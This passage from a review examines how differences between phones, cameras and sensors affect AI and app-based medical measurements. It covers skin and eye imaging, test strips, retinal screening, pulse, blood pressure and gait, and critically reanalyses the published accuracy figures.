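| Lens and sensor | Sharpness, noise, response to each colour | Thin lines, small lesions |
| Merging of frames | Noise and blur; a moving subject can smear | Edges on an eye or an unsteady hand |
| White balance | The tint of the whole picture | Redness, yellowing, skin colour |
| Tone mapping | Brightness and contrast | A faint line on a test strip |
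| Noise reduction and sharpening | Fine texture; edges can gain a false outline | The border of a mole |
| Automatic enhancement | Colour and smoothness, sometimes of faces in particular | Skin texture and tone |
| Compression | Fine detail and small colour differences | Gradual colour boundaries |

The user has little control over how the phone takes a picture. Many phones capture frames continuously while the camera is open and keep the latest ones in memory, as Delbracio and colleagues describe. When the user presses the button, the phone merges those stored frames.

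Knowing the phone model isn't enough to know how the phone processes an image. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, point out that many manufacturers use other companies' chips for part of the processing, and that the processing can vary with the scene. They also cite reports that phones sold under one model name may contain different image processors. Even the raw files some phones offer may already have been partly processed.

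Trivial differences in how phones store pictures can also affect results. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) describes a model that estimates the cloudiness of water from photographs. The model was trained on pictures from a Samsung phone and made large errors on pictures from a Huawei phone, even under controlled lighting. The two phones stored pictures in different orientations, and the software ignored the tag that records this, so the model received the Huawei pictures turned on their side. Turning them back reduced the average error only from 7.0 to 6.5 units, so most of the error had some other cause.

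### Similar accuracy, different answers

Cidon and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of phones among these studies, though with everyday objects instead of patients. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room: a Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, and cheaper LG, HTC and Motorola models. Each phone photographed the same pictures of bottles and bags, and one image-recognition network classified every photograph.

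The network was right 59–64% of the time on every phone, but for 14–17% of the pictures, it was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. Two phones can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures, which in a medical test would mean wrong results for different patients.

The network's answers can differ even between photos from the same phone. A Galaxy S10 took two photos of a water bottle moments apart, without being touched in between, and the network labeled one a water bottle and the other a bubble. But its answers differed much less often between photos from one phone than between photos from different phones. In most of the cases where the answers differed, the network had low confidence. The equivalent in a diagnostic test is a patient whose score is so close to the threshold that a small change in the picture is enough to reverse the result.

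The researchers then took raw files from the iPhone and the Galaxy and varied one step at a time. Saving them as JPEGs at three quality levels changed accuracy by only half a percentage point, but 7.6% of the pictures got a right answer at one level and a wrong one at another. The share of pictures with such mixed results was 9.7% across four file formats, and 14.1% when the team converted the raw files with two desktop programs as a stand-in for two phones' image processing. The team found no sign that the phone's processor or operating system had much effect.

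Two desktop programs processing the same sensor data therefore disagreed about as much as five complete phones did. This suggests that the disagreement comes mainly from processing rather than lenses, although desktop programs may differ from each other more than phones do. The pattern also appeared in the British skin study by Marsden and colleagues, where sensitivity was steady across three phones but the label for an individual mark often changed. Reporting only the accuracy on each phone does not reveal this kind of disagreement.

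### Colour

Phones can record colour differently enough to change a medical measurement. In the Korean comparison of a professional camera, a tablet and a phone, Kang and Kim measured skin for lightness (L*), red against green (a*) and yellow against blue (b*). Average redness was 17.9 on the camera and between 10.1 and 10.5 on the other two devices. Yellowness was 29.1 on the camera and about half that on the others.

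Dermatologists often grade skin colour by the Individual Typology Angle, arctan((L* − 50)/b*), where a higher angle means lighter skin. Using the study's average values, the professional camera gives arctan(14.9/29.1), or about 27 degrees. The phone, with a lightness (L*) of 60.6, gives about 36 degrees, and the tablet, with 53.2, gives about 12. The usual grading calls 10 to 28 degrees "tan" and 28 to 41 "intermediate", so the same group of faces would be tan on the camera, intermediate on the phone, and tan but close to brown on the tablet.

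Lighting is unlikely to explain the difference between the phone and the tablet, because both were used in the same waiting room. Such differences matter for fairness as well as diagnosis. If a developer checked that an app works equally well on dark and light skin by estimating users' skin colour from their own photographs, differences between phones could put some people in the wrong group.

More expensive phones do not necessarily take more accurate pictures. Giorgetti, Pascali and colleagues (2023), in *Routine Photography of Injuries*, photographed ten injuries with a cheap Huawei, a mid-range Samsung, an iPhone XR and a professional camera. Three pathologists rated the iPhone's pictures highest for visual impact and the professional camera's highest for faithfulness to the real injury. Of the three phones, the Huawei came closest to the professional camera in colour. Ten injuries are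 too few to rank phones, but the results are consistent with phones processing pictures to look good.

According to *General data protection regulation*, a proposal on forensic photography, automatic white balance can still leave colour errors, and phone software tends to favour lighter skin. The proposal recommends photographing a coloured lesion with the same device each time, and *Photography in dermatology* gives similar advice to doctors who follow a skin condition over months. An app that tracks a mole over time cannot rely on the same phone being used each time, and a new phone's camera may make the mole seem to change colour when it hasn't.

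### Test strips

Lateral flow tests use the kind of paper strip found in home COVID-19 tests. A control line shows that the strip has worked, and one or two further lines show a positive result. Reading a strip is much simpler than judging a skin mark because the strip is flat, its layout is known, and the only question is whether a line is there.

Bermejo-Peláez, Darias and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation*, trained a model to read 17 types of test strip for malaria, COVID-19, Chagas disease and a fungal infection. The app, TiraSpot, comes from Spotlab, a Madrid company that employs several of the researchers. It shows an outline on the camera view to help the user line up the strip, then asks them to confirm that the picture is sharp. The app crops the picture to the lines and adjusts it so that every image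 has the same average and spread in each colour channel. This removes any overall tint or darkness, which is probably one reason the choice of phone had little effect on the results.

The researchers tested the model on strip types that were not in its training data. For the first test line, the average ROC-AUC was 0.953, and it rose to 0.994 after they added 50 images of the new type to the training data. For the second test line, the ROC-AUC was 0.837 without such images, and the model detected only 70% of the lines that human readers had seen. Many of these lines were so faint that they barely showed in the photographs.

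To test whether the phone mattered, the team photographed three types of COVID-19 strip, each with nine phones. For every strip, they compared each phone's accuracy with the average of the other phones that photographed it. They then shuffled the phone labels 3,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. The p-values for the three types were 0.71, 0.11 and 0.47, so there was no consistent phone effect. A Xiaomi Mi9T and a Moto E6 Play each stood out on one type of strip, but with 27 comparisons at the 95% level, one or two would do so by chance.

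The design is good because each strip serves as its own control, but the result does not show that the phones are equivalent. A phone needed only five shared strips to be included, and with five strips a single error changes its accuracy by 20 percentage points. The researchers tested whether they could detect a difference, not whether any difference was too small to matter. A phone's contrast settings should also matter most for faint lines, and an average over all strips could hide a problem reading those lines. Accuracy here means agreement with people who read the strips, so if an infected person's strip shows no line, a negative reading counts as correct.

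### Cervical images: the camera or the country?

In many poorer countries, health workers look for signs of cervical cancer by eye, and a model that reads photographs of the cervix could help them. Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues trained such a model on 17,013 images of 9,462 women, taken with specialised cervical cameras and professional digital cameras (*Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, 2023). It sorts images into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer.

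On new images from the same cameras, the model's ROC-AUC was 0.88 for separating normal images from the rest and 0.82 for separating precancer or cancer from the rest. On pictures taken with a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand, these figures fell to 0.65 and 0.60, and the model classified none of the pictures as normal.

The team next trained a model on the original images plus J8 images from every country except Bolivia, then tested it on images from Bolivia. It scored 0.70 and 0.79. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that changing the camera hurts the model's performance more than changing the country. They add that the J8 images form their own cluster on a map of the features the model extracts, and that images from different countries overlap within that cluster.

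The data only partly support this. All the J8 images came from the new project, which recruited women differently from the earlier studies and from one country to another. Brazil, for example, contributed only women with confirmed lesions, while Cameroon, Kenya and Thailand contributed women with a positive visual inspection. When the team added J8 images to the training data, it also added women from these countries and diagnoses assigned by the project's own reviewers. Any of these changes could have improved the results in Bolivia. The improvement was large for precancer, but the score for normal images rose only from 0.65 to 0.70, and those two scores come from different groups of women.

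The experiment shows that a model can work moderately well in a country absent from its training data, provided that those data include the same phone and similar clinics. To separate the effect of the camera from that of the country, the researchers would have to photograph the same women with both the old and the new cameras.

The model consistently gave similar scores to two pictures of the same woman, even on the J8 before retraining, when it had lost most of its ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. Getting the same answer from a second photograph on the same phone is therefore little evidence that the answer is right.

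Retraining on J8 photographs from a modest number of women restored much of the lost performance. This is practical for a programme that buys one phone model for all its clinics, but not for an app that anyone can install on any phone.

### Skin

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Classification for Diagnosis of Skin Cancer* (2019) warned that models trained on high-quality images do worse on pictures from a different type of camera, and that pictures patients take themselves are often of poor quality. More recently, *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection* traced colour errors in skin cancer images to device limits, uneven lighting and automatic camera settings.

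Independent testing remains rare. Loghin, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, reviewed 33 studies of models for fungal infections of the skin and nails, leaving out weaker studies that relied only on pictures from the internet or public databases. Only one of the 33 had a complete external validation. When other researchers re-evaluated one published model, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.75. None of the 13 studies based on pictures of patients' skin or nails reported results by skin type.

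*Feasibility study of an AI-powered mobile app to support cutaneous leishmaniasis diagnosis* (Okita, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian phone app for detecting this parasitic disease, which causes skin ulcers. The team trained a model on 1,224 phone photographs from the archives of hospitals in Brazil, half of them showing the disease. The app works offline and asks for another picture if the first is blurred. Health workers at two specialist centres in the Amazon then used it with patients, on 386 skin lesions.

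The study's "real-world" analysis covers 206 of those lesions. The app flagged 85 of the 92 that were leishmaniasis, a sensitivity of 92%, but it also wrongly flagged 74 of the 114 others, a specificity of 35%.

It is hard to say how far this falls short of the laboratory result, because the published laboratory figures conflict. The paper gives an accuracy of 0.81, a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.49, but accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it cannot be higher than both. If half the test images showed leishmaniasis, as in the full dataset, that accuracy and sensitivity imply a specificity of about 0.86, which also agrees with the paper's figure for the share of positive results that were correct (0.84). If 0.86 is right, specificity fell to 0.35 in the clinics while sensitivity rose from 0.76 to 0.92.

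A general rise in scores with a fixed threshold would produce this pattern. New phones could cause such a rise, and so could new patients or photographers. Unfamiliar diseases explain only a little of the change, since specificity rose only to 42% when the researchers left out the 69 lesions whose diagnoses were not in the training data.

In this study, "real-world" describes the mix of diagnoses, not the phones. The researchers supplied seven phones of two models, the Moto G34 and the iPhone 11. The cervical project used one phone model, and Marsden and colleagues used three. Such studies can show whether an app works in a busy clinic, but they provide little evidence of how well it works on patients' own phones.

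The Brazilian researchers also excluded 145 lesions, 38% of the total, that had no final diagnosis. If doctors were more likely to complete the tests when a lesion looked typical, the remaining lesions would be easier to classify than those the app was used on in practice.

People can also show a photograph of a rash to a general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT. None of these skin studies tested one, and their results do not apply to such assistants. An assistant may accept a picture that a dedicated app would reject, and it usually answers in text instead of giving a score with a fixed threshold. Its developer can also replace the model at any time. A convincing test would need patients' own photographs, confirmed diagnoses and a record of which version of the assistant gave each answer.

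### Eye cancers photographed at home

CaptureTumor is one of the few systems that researchers have tested on pictures people took at home. It screens for cancers on the surface of the eye and the eyelids. Its Chinese developers trained it on photographs from slit lamps, the microscopes eye doctors use, and then adapted it to phones.

AJMC's *Smartphone-Enabled Imaging Part of Strategy in Screening Rare Ocular Malignancies* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC for telling malignant from benign growths of 0.945 on slit-lamp images and 0.787 on ordinary phone pictures. The developers blamed blurred focus, growths that filled too little of the frame, and poor exposure. After they made changes to address these problems, the ROC-AUC reached 0.905. Part of that gain may come from the difference in pictures, since the 0.787 came from existing phone images and the 0.905 from a new group of patients.

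The last stage took place in people's homes. According to The Ophthalmologist's *Smartphones Spot Ocular Malignancies* (2026), the campaign reached about 256,000 people through television, social media and other channels, and 13,243 of them opened the app, which runs inside the messaging service WeChat and guides users on lighting, focus and framing. Only 614 completed the screening, and the researchers kept 535 after excluding people whose pictures were too poor. Veeva's *artificial intelligence assisted screening of malignant pigmented tumors on the ocular surface*, a copy of the trial's registration, shows that only people with dark-brown growths were eligible, so the results don't apply to pale or pink tumours.

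Tissue samples confirmed 20 cancers, 19 of them previously undiagnosed, which is a benefit for those patients. The trial's reported ROC-AUC was 0.977, with a sensitivity of 89.3% and a specificity of 95.9%. There are reasons to doubt these figures, which are better than those from the earlier, more controlled phone stage.

Cappellani, Zeppieri and colleagues (2026) explain the main problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Ocular Surface Oncology*. Tissue samples came mostly from participants who had surgery. For the others, the researchers relied on a doctor's examination or a remote assessment. People the app rated low risk were less likely to have a tissue test, so a cancer the app missed could be counted as a correct negative. This verification bias raises the app's apparent sensitivity.

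The bias grows with the number of cancers that went unnoticed, and even a few would lower the sensitivity substantially. The reported sensitivity of 89.3% cannot come from the 20 confirmed cancers, because 18 out of 20 is 90% and 17 out of 20 is 85%. The smallest group that gives 89.3% is 28, of which the app would have caught 25. Cappellani and colleagues also note that the main report leaves the denominator unclear. If there were 28 known cases and five more among the nearly 500 people with a low-risk result, the true sensitivity would be 25 out of 33, or 76%, while specificity would barely change.

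The published margins of error are also too narrow. Ophthalmology Times' *Self-Screening for Ocular Surface Malignancies Using a Smartphone* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.7–91.9% for sensitivity, which is exactly what the standard formula for a proportion gives if all 535 participants had cancer. The intervals for specificity and ROC-AUC also match that formula with 535 people. With 28 cases, the interval for sensitivity would run from about 73% to 96%.

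### People whose pictures fail

Retinal screening has a longer record than most camera-based tests. Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, can reveal damage from diabetes before a person loses sight. An ordinary phone cannot easily take these photographs, so "smartphone" systems usually add special optics.

Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* (2026) describes a test in Pune, India, of Medios-AI, software that runs offline on the Remidio Fundus on Phone, a handheld retinal camera built around a phone. Staff photographed 193 adults after dilating their pupils with drops, and two eye specialists graded pictures of the same eyes from a larger camera. The software detected disease of any kind with 99.3% sensitivity and 95.7% specificity, but its sensitivity for diabetic eye disease alone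 was 84.6%. Most of the diabetic cases it missed must therefore have received some other positive result, which would still send the patient to a specialist.

An earlier evaluation of AI on Remidio photographs, cited in *Examining the Role of Telemedicine in Diabetic Retinopathy*, found 100% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It counted only diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral, so the two evaluations are not directly comparable. Neither applies to a user's own phone, because clinics buy this kind of camera as a complete instrument.

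As is common, the Pune researchers also excluded ungradable images, those too poor to read. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, cite a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies in which AI screening for diabetic eye disease had 94% sensitivity and 89% specificity on gradable images. They warn that such figures can make a screening programme look safer and more effective than it is. Cataracts, small pupils and old age make ungradable images more likely, and the people affected may already have poorer access to care.

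Suppose a programme photographs 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 100 have the eye disease. The pictures are ungradable for 20% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it. If the software performs on the rest as it did in the pooled analysis, it finds 75 of the 80 diseased people with gradable pictures. The programme's true performance also depends on what happens to the 110 people whose pictures are ungradable.

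| People with ungradable pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The study leaves them out | 94% | 89% |
| The clinic sends them home | 75% | 90% |
| The clinic refers them all to a specialist | 95% | 80% |

Referring everyone protects patients but raises unnecessary referrals from 89 to 179. Sending people home misses a quarter of cases, and neither approach achieves the published accuracy.

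The same problem affects tests on people's own phones. CaptureTumor's developers excluded 79 of the 614 people who completed home screening, about one in eight, from its accuracy figures. Chen and Chen recommend that programmes report ungradable rates by device as well as by site, age and other characteristics. Without those rates, a comparison of phones can mislead. An app that rejected 5% of pictures from one phone and 30% from another could show the same sensitivity and specificity on both, even though owners of the second phone would be six times as likely to get no result.

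## Do pulse, blood pressure and movement measurements hold across devices?

A skin model needs the phone's camera to get colours and edges right. Measuring pulse with the same camera is much less demanding, because the software only has to detect when the brightness rises and falls. Estimating blood pressure takes far more detail. The detail needed for movement tests depends on what they measure.

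### How light shows a pulse

Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse from small changes in how much light the skin reflects or lets through. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels under the skin. Blood absorbs light, so slightly less light reaches the sensor during each surge.

To measure a pulse at the fingertip, the user covers the camera lens with a finger, often with the flash on. The camera typically films at about 30 frames a second, and each frame is an almost uniform red blur. The software averages each colour over the whole frame and plots the averages against time, which gives a wave with one main peak per heartbeat. It then removes slow drift, finds the peaks or the strongest frequency, and converts the result to beats per minute.

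In an example from *A High-Throughput Platform to Bench Test Smartphone-Based Heart Rate Measurements* (Poh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the pulse moves the phone camera's blue channel by only one or two of its 256 brightness levels. A single pixel could not trace such a small wave, but the average of many slightly noisy pixels can, because it can fall between whole levels.

Several things can disturb the pulse wave before the software analyses it. Automatic exposure brightens a darkening picture, which counteracts the change the app measures. Phone flashes differ in colour and steadiness. A finger that presses too hard narrows the blood vessels, and a finger that slips changes the brightness more than the pulse does. Darker skin absorbs more of the light, which weakens the signal. A busy phone may also skip frames.

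Face video works on the same principle without contact. The software finds an area of skin in each frame and tracks its colour in room light. The signal is fainter than at the fingertip, and head movements or a flickering lamp can obscure it. A watch holds its own small lights and a light detector against the wrist, so room light and photographic processing matter much less. Its main sources of error are arm movement, a loose strap and tattoos under the sensor.

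### Why pulse rate survives a poor sensor

When the heart beats regularly, the light from the finger repeats every T seconds. A phone may dim the wave, round off its peaks or delay it, but if it does the same to every beat, the recorded wave still repeats every T seconds and gives the correct pulse rate, 60/T beats per minute. Unless noise hides the wave altogether, errors in the pulse rate must come from faults that vary over time, such as a lost frame or a moving finger.

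Poh and colleagues at Google built a rig for testing pulse measurement on real phones. A box holds up to 12 phones facing a monitor, which plays artificial pulse videos with known rates. The 20 videos covered five rates from 60 to 180 beats per minute, each at four signal strengths. On a Pixel 3 running Google Fit, an app that measures the pulse with a finger on the camera, the average error in the rate was 0.11%. The shape of the recorded wave was less accurate. Its correlation with the wave in the video was 0.92, which leaves about 15% of the variation in the recorded wave unexplained (1 − 0.92²).

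The researchers then tested 20 phone models from seven manufacturers. The average error ranged from 0.11% to 5.19%, within the 10% that the US standard for consumer heart rate monitors allows. The LG Nexus 5X did worst. Its errors came at high pulse rates, when it often dropped frames. At 30 frames a second, a heartbeat lasts 30 frames if the pulse is 60 but only 10 if it is 180, so a few dropped frames in a row can cause the phone to miss a whole peak.

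In the last stage, 74 people each used nine of the same 20 phone models, with a fingertip pulse oximeter as the reference. About a third of them had the darkest of the six standard skin types. Average errors for the models ranged from 1.74% to 5.11%. The Galaxy Note 20 Ultra had the highest error because the phone moved during two readings, and both false pulse rates matched the rhythm of the movement. The Nexus 5X had an error of only 1.96% this time, but nobody using it had a pulse much above 125, so a study in people alone would have missed its fault.

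The 10% limit is lenient, since it allows an average error of 15 beats per minute at a pulse of 150. All 20 phones passed, so the researchers could not tell whether the rig would catch an inaccurate one. The rig also can't imitate the pressure of a finger or the phone's flash, and the researchers tested only their employer's app. Even so, 20 quite different phones gave usable pulse rates without adjustment to the hardware.

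Face video often fails to produce a pulse reading. *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (2025) describes a system that uses it to measure the pulse while people use their phones as usual. The system succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 20% for an earlier system on tablets. About 95% of its readings fell between 11.3 beats per minute below the reference and 10.3 above it. The researchers trained their models to be less sensitive to skin pigment, and accuracy met the target they had set in advance for all skin-tone groups. A 43% success rate may be enough for a daily resting pulse, which can draw on many attempts, but it would frustrate someone who wants a single reading immediately.

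### Why blood pressure is harder

Doctors give blood pressure as two numbers in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), systolic for the peak at each heartbeat and diastolic for the low point between beats. A cuff measures them by squeezing the arm with a known pressure and detecting how the artery responds. A camera has no known pressure to compare with, so software has to infer blood pressure from signals that tend to vary with it, such as the shape of the pulse wave or the time the pulse takes to travel between two points.

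The signs of blood pressure in the pulse wave also depend on age, arterial stiffness and other factors. Many systems therefore have the user take a cuff reading first, then convert later changes in the wave into changes from that reading. The American Heart Association's *Cuffless Devices for the Measurement of Blood Pressure* (2025) explains that the output is often a change relative to this calibration, not a direct measurement.

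Some distortions can change a blood pressure estimate without affecting the pulse rate. This happens if exposure control flattens every beat or a low frame rate rounds off every peak. Posture also matters because of the weight of the blood, and lowering the hand by 10 centimetres raises the pressure in its arteries by about 8 mmHg. Calibration also includes whatever distortion the phone added to the pulse wave at the time, so a new phone, or possibly an update to the old one, would require a new cuff reading.

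*Contactless and Calibration-Free Blood Pressure and Pulse Rate Monitor* found that Lifelight, an app that reads both measures from the face with an ordinary phone or tablet, was more accurate for pulse than for blood pressure. Its typical pulse error was 1.3 beats per minute. For people with normal or moderately high blood pressure, its systolic readings had a mean error of 6.5 mmHg and a standard deviation of 12.9 mmHg, while international standards allow a mean error of up to 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg. If the errors follow a bell curve, about half of those readings were wrong by more than 10 mmHg. The app recognised high blood pressure with 70.1% sensitivity and 71.7% specificity.

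### The Instant Blood Pressure app

The best-documented failure is Instant Blood Pressure, an iPhone app that the California company AuraLife sold for $4.99 from June 2014 to July 2015. People downloaded it more than 148,000 times. The user put a finger over the camera and flash and held the phone's microphone against the chest. The app also used the person's age, sex, height and weight, but AuraLife never revealed how the app calculated a reading.

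*User experience of instant blood pressure* (Plante, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2018) summarises the team's 2016 accuracy study of the Instant Blood Pressure app. In August and September 2015, the team recruited adults with and without high blood pressure, mostly at Johns Hopkins clinics. After sitting quietly for five minutes, each person had two readings from the app and two from a validated automatic arm cuff, in random order. The app's systolic readings differed from the cuff's by 12.4 mmHg on average and its diastolic readings by 10.1. When the cuff showed high blood pressure (140/90 or above), the app gave a reading below that level 78% of the time, so its sensitivity was about 22%.

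The group averages did not show this. The app's first systolic reading averaged 125 mmHg, and the cuff's average for nearly the same people was 126. But the standard deviation was 12 for the app and 17 for the cuff, so the app's readings clustered closer to the middle, which hides high blood pressure.

*Auralife Instant Blood Pressure App in Measuring Resting Heart Rate* (Plante, 2018) reports that age, sex, height and weight explained 12% of the variation in the cuff's systolic readings but 66% of the variation in the app's. For diastolic readings, the figures were 12% and 82%. The app seems to have reported mostly what is usual for a person with the age and build the user typed in, which resembles shortcut learning. If so, anyone whose blood pressure was unusually high for their age would get a falsely reassuring reading.

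The app measured the pulse well. Its readings differed from the cuff monitor's by 2.8 beats per minute on average, and the typed-in details explained about as little of the variation in the app's readings (16%) as in the monitor's (19%). The camera evidently got a good enough signal from the finger to measure a pulse.

AuraLife disputed the blood pressure results. *Critical Flaws in the Validation of the Instant Blood Pressure Smartphone App* (Plante, Appel and Martin, 2016) replies to four objections, including one about the app's limited range. Archdeacon, one of the developers, told reporters that the app was not designed to measure above 158/99, according to Lincoln Daily News. That limit does not explain why the app missed high blood pressure, because it could still have reported 150/95. The company also suggested that the study procedure had disturbed people's circulation. If so, their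 pulse should also have changed, but it hardly did. This evidence is indirect, since posture can alter blood pressure with little effect on the pulse, but the company would still have to explain why the error so closely followed the details users typed in.

The researchers used only an iPhone 5s and an iPhone 6, so differences between phones did not cause the failure. The app's readings could have agreed on every phone on sale and still been useless. Of the 81 people who answered a survey after using the app, 52% thought it accurate, and that view was about as common among people whose reading was far from their own guess as among those whose reading was close. The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against misleading advertising, later pursued AuraLife over its accuracy claims, and the company settled.

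### Newer devices without a cuff

Devices have improved since 2015, but studies often test them under favorable conditions. The American Heart Association warns that movement, posture and sensor position strongly affect accuracy, while most validation takes place immediately after calibration, with people sitting still.

*Reliability and Safety of Smartwatch Blood Pressure and Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Madeira, 2026) tested the Samsung Galaxy Watch 6 on fifty adults aged 50 to 89. Participants sat quietly while researchers calibrated the watch with three cuff readings. The watch and the same cuff monitor then took three simultaneous readings, five minutes apart. Systolic pressure averaged 134.9 mmHg on the watch and 135.6 on the cuff, and the agreement score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But a watch that only repeated its calibration would also have scored well, because blood pressure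 differs far more between people than it changes in one seated person within 15 minutes.

The separate rounds show better how well the watch followed changes. Between the first and third rounds, average systolic pressure fell by 6.1 mmHg on the cuff, probably because people relaxed, but by only 2.2 on the watch. Diastolic pressure fell by 5.6 on the cuff and 0.7 on the watch. The watch's diastolic readings were too low in the first round and too high in the next two, so the errors cancelled in the overall average. These are small changes in a small group, but a device calibrated this way is meant to follow changes.

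Models estimate blood pressure less accurately without a cuff reading to start from. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff trained five neural networks on fingertip PPG recordings from patients in surgery and intensive care (*Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, 2025). The best network's average systolic error was 9.0 mmHg for patients who also appeared in its training data and 13.9 mmHg for new patients. On four outside datasets, this error ranged from 10.0 to 18.6 mmHg.

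The network's errors on the four outside datasets were in much the same range as those expected from a program that gives everyone the dataset's average blood pressure. If blood pressures follow a bell curve, that program would be wrong by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, or 8.9, 12.2, 16.4 and 17.4 mmHg for the four datasets. The program would need to know each dataset's average, which the network did not know, and Moulaeifard and colleagues find that differences in blood pressure between the datasets strongly influenced performance. Still, the comparison suggests that the network learned little from the wave that would hold for new people on new equipment. Two of the outside datasets also came from the same family of hospital databases as part of the training data, so a consumer phone would probably be a harder test.

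Some phone apps have done better in calm surroundings. *Blood pressure measurements with the OptiBP smartphone app* (Schoettker, Degott and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include the app's developers, reported that OptiBP met international accuracy criteria in an office setting. When other researchers tried it in intensive care, it could not measure blood pressure in 8 of 30 patients (*Evaluation of a novel optical smartphone blood pressure application*). In *Comparability of a Blood-Pressure-Monitoring Smartphone Application with Conventional Measurements*, an app calibrated to a cuff was off by less than 3 mmHg on average after the researchers discarded 225 of its 308 readings for poor quality. Of the remaining 83 readings, 10 still differed from the cuff by more than 15 mmHg.

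Apple's watch alerts people who may have high blood pressure but doesn't give a reading. In a 30-day study summarised in epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026), it alerted 41.2% of people with undiagnosed high blood pressure and 7.7% of people without it. If one user in five has the condition, an alert raises a user's probability of having it from 20% to 57%, while no alert lowers it only to 14%.

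*Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* covers 33 studies of cuffless devices, which are difficult to compare because the studies used different calibration methods, reference instruments and standards. The European Society of Hypertension now has criteria specifically for cuffless devices. Its main test for automatic wearables covers people both awake and asleep. Blood pressure normally falls at night, so a device that only repeated its calibration value should fail. Hongyo, Hirayama and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm*.

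### Movement sensors

Phones and watches detect movement with an accelerometer, which measures acceleration in three directions, and usually a gyroscope, which measures rotation. A phone lying still on a table should measure only gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. But sensors have a bias, which adds a constant error, and a gain, which scales every reading up or down. *Enhancing Causal Estimation through Unlabeled Offline Data* (2022) adds differences in resolution and in how often and how regularly each phone takes a reading.

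*Smart Devices are Different* (Stisen and colleagues, 2015) was an early study of how differences between devices affect activity recognition. The researchers examined 36 phones and watches of 13 models from four manufacturers, and recorded nine people doing everyday activities. According to *Combining Public Human Activity Recognition Datasets to Mitigate Labeled Data Scarcity* (2023), each person wore eight phones in a tight pouch at the waist, along with four watches, while walking, cycling, climbing stairs, sitting or standing. The devices took between 50 and 200 readings a second. Because the phones in a pouch all recorded the same movements, most of the disagreement between them must have come from the phones themselves. These differences made activity recognition software perform significantly worse, and the size of the loss depended on both the device and the type of recognition model.

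*A Case-Study on Variations Observed in Accelerometers Across Devices* (Alvarado, Quadri and colleagues, 2022) compared three devices recording the same actions. The largest differences were between devices with different sensitivities and sampling frequencies, but recordings varied even when the person, activity and type of sensor stayed the same.

### Floodlight Open

Floodlight Open, Kriara and colleagues' study of phone-based tests, found much less variation. The drug company Roche offered the app to adults with and without multiple sclerosis in 17 countries, on whatever phone they owned. Kriara and colleagues took each person's first valid attempt at six tests, adjusted the scores for age, sex and disease, and compared groups of phones. They checked whether the differences could be due to chance by shuffling the labels, as the test-strip researchers did.

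The table compares iPhones with Android devices on five of the six tests. The last column is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations and expressed as a share of the Android average.

| Test | Sensor | iPhone average | Android average | Largest difference the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching symbols to digits | Touchscreen | 63.1 correct | 61.8 correct | 4% |
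| Pinching shapes on the screen | Touchscreen | 41.5 pinches | 38.4 pinches | 12% |
| Standing still | Accelerometer | 28.2 m/s² of sway | 28.4 m/s² of sway | 14% |
| Turning while walking | Accelerometer, gyroscope | 1.59 radians/s | 1.59 radians/s | 4% |
| Walking for two minutes | Accelerometer | 195.9 steps | 191.9 steps | 5% |

Only the pinching test gave significantly different results on iPhones and Android devices. It was also the only test on which particular models stood out, with an iPhone SE, two versions of the iPhone X and the iPhone 11 differing from the other models by 11–15%. Models needed at least 20 users to be compared, a minimum that 17 models met overall and 16 met on this test.

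The evidence that phones agree is fairly strong for turning speed, where a difference of more than 4% would be surprising. It is weaker for the balance test. The two averages are almost identical, but people's scores varied so much that a gap of 14% could have gone unnoticed. Average sway was 30% lower on phones running Android 8 than on other Android versions, but with only 23 users, even that difference was not statistically significant. Kriara and colleagues acknowledge that high variability may have hidden differences and that formal equivalence tests are still needed. They recommend giving each participant the same set of phones and deciding in advance how large a difference is acceptable.

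The app's quality check also excluded people whose phones took 33 or fewer sensor readings a second, even temporarily, because gait measurements become unreliable below that rate. It excluded only 34 of 2,010 participants, but 29 of them had Android phones. The check removed about 7% of Android users, compared with 0.3% of iPhone users. The finding that differences were small applies only to phones that passed the check, and the other 189 models had too few users to compare separately.

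Floodlight's results are consistent with the 2015 findings. Stisen and colleagues gave models the detailed movement signal, which clearly shows differences between sensors. Before comparing people, the Floodlight app reduces the signal to a few simple quantities, such as the number of steps, which stays the same even if a sensor exaggerates every movement by 5%.

### Which quantities tolerate varied hardware

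Pulse rate and step counts work on varied hardware because both depend on counting a repeating pattern, and a phone that distorts every repetition equally doesn't change the count. Turning speed depends on the size of the signal, so an error in the gyroscope's gain would change it, but the gyroscopes in these phones seem to agree well enough. All three measurements still need a check for missing data, and pulse also needs a check for movement.

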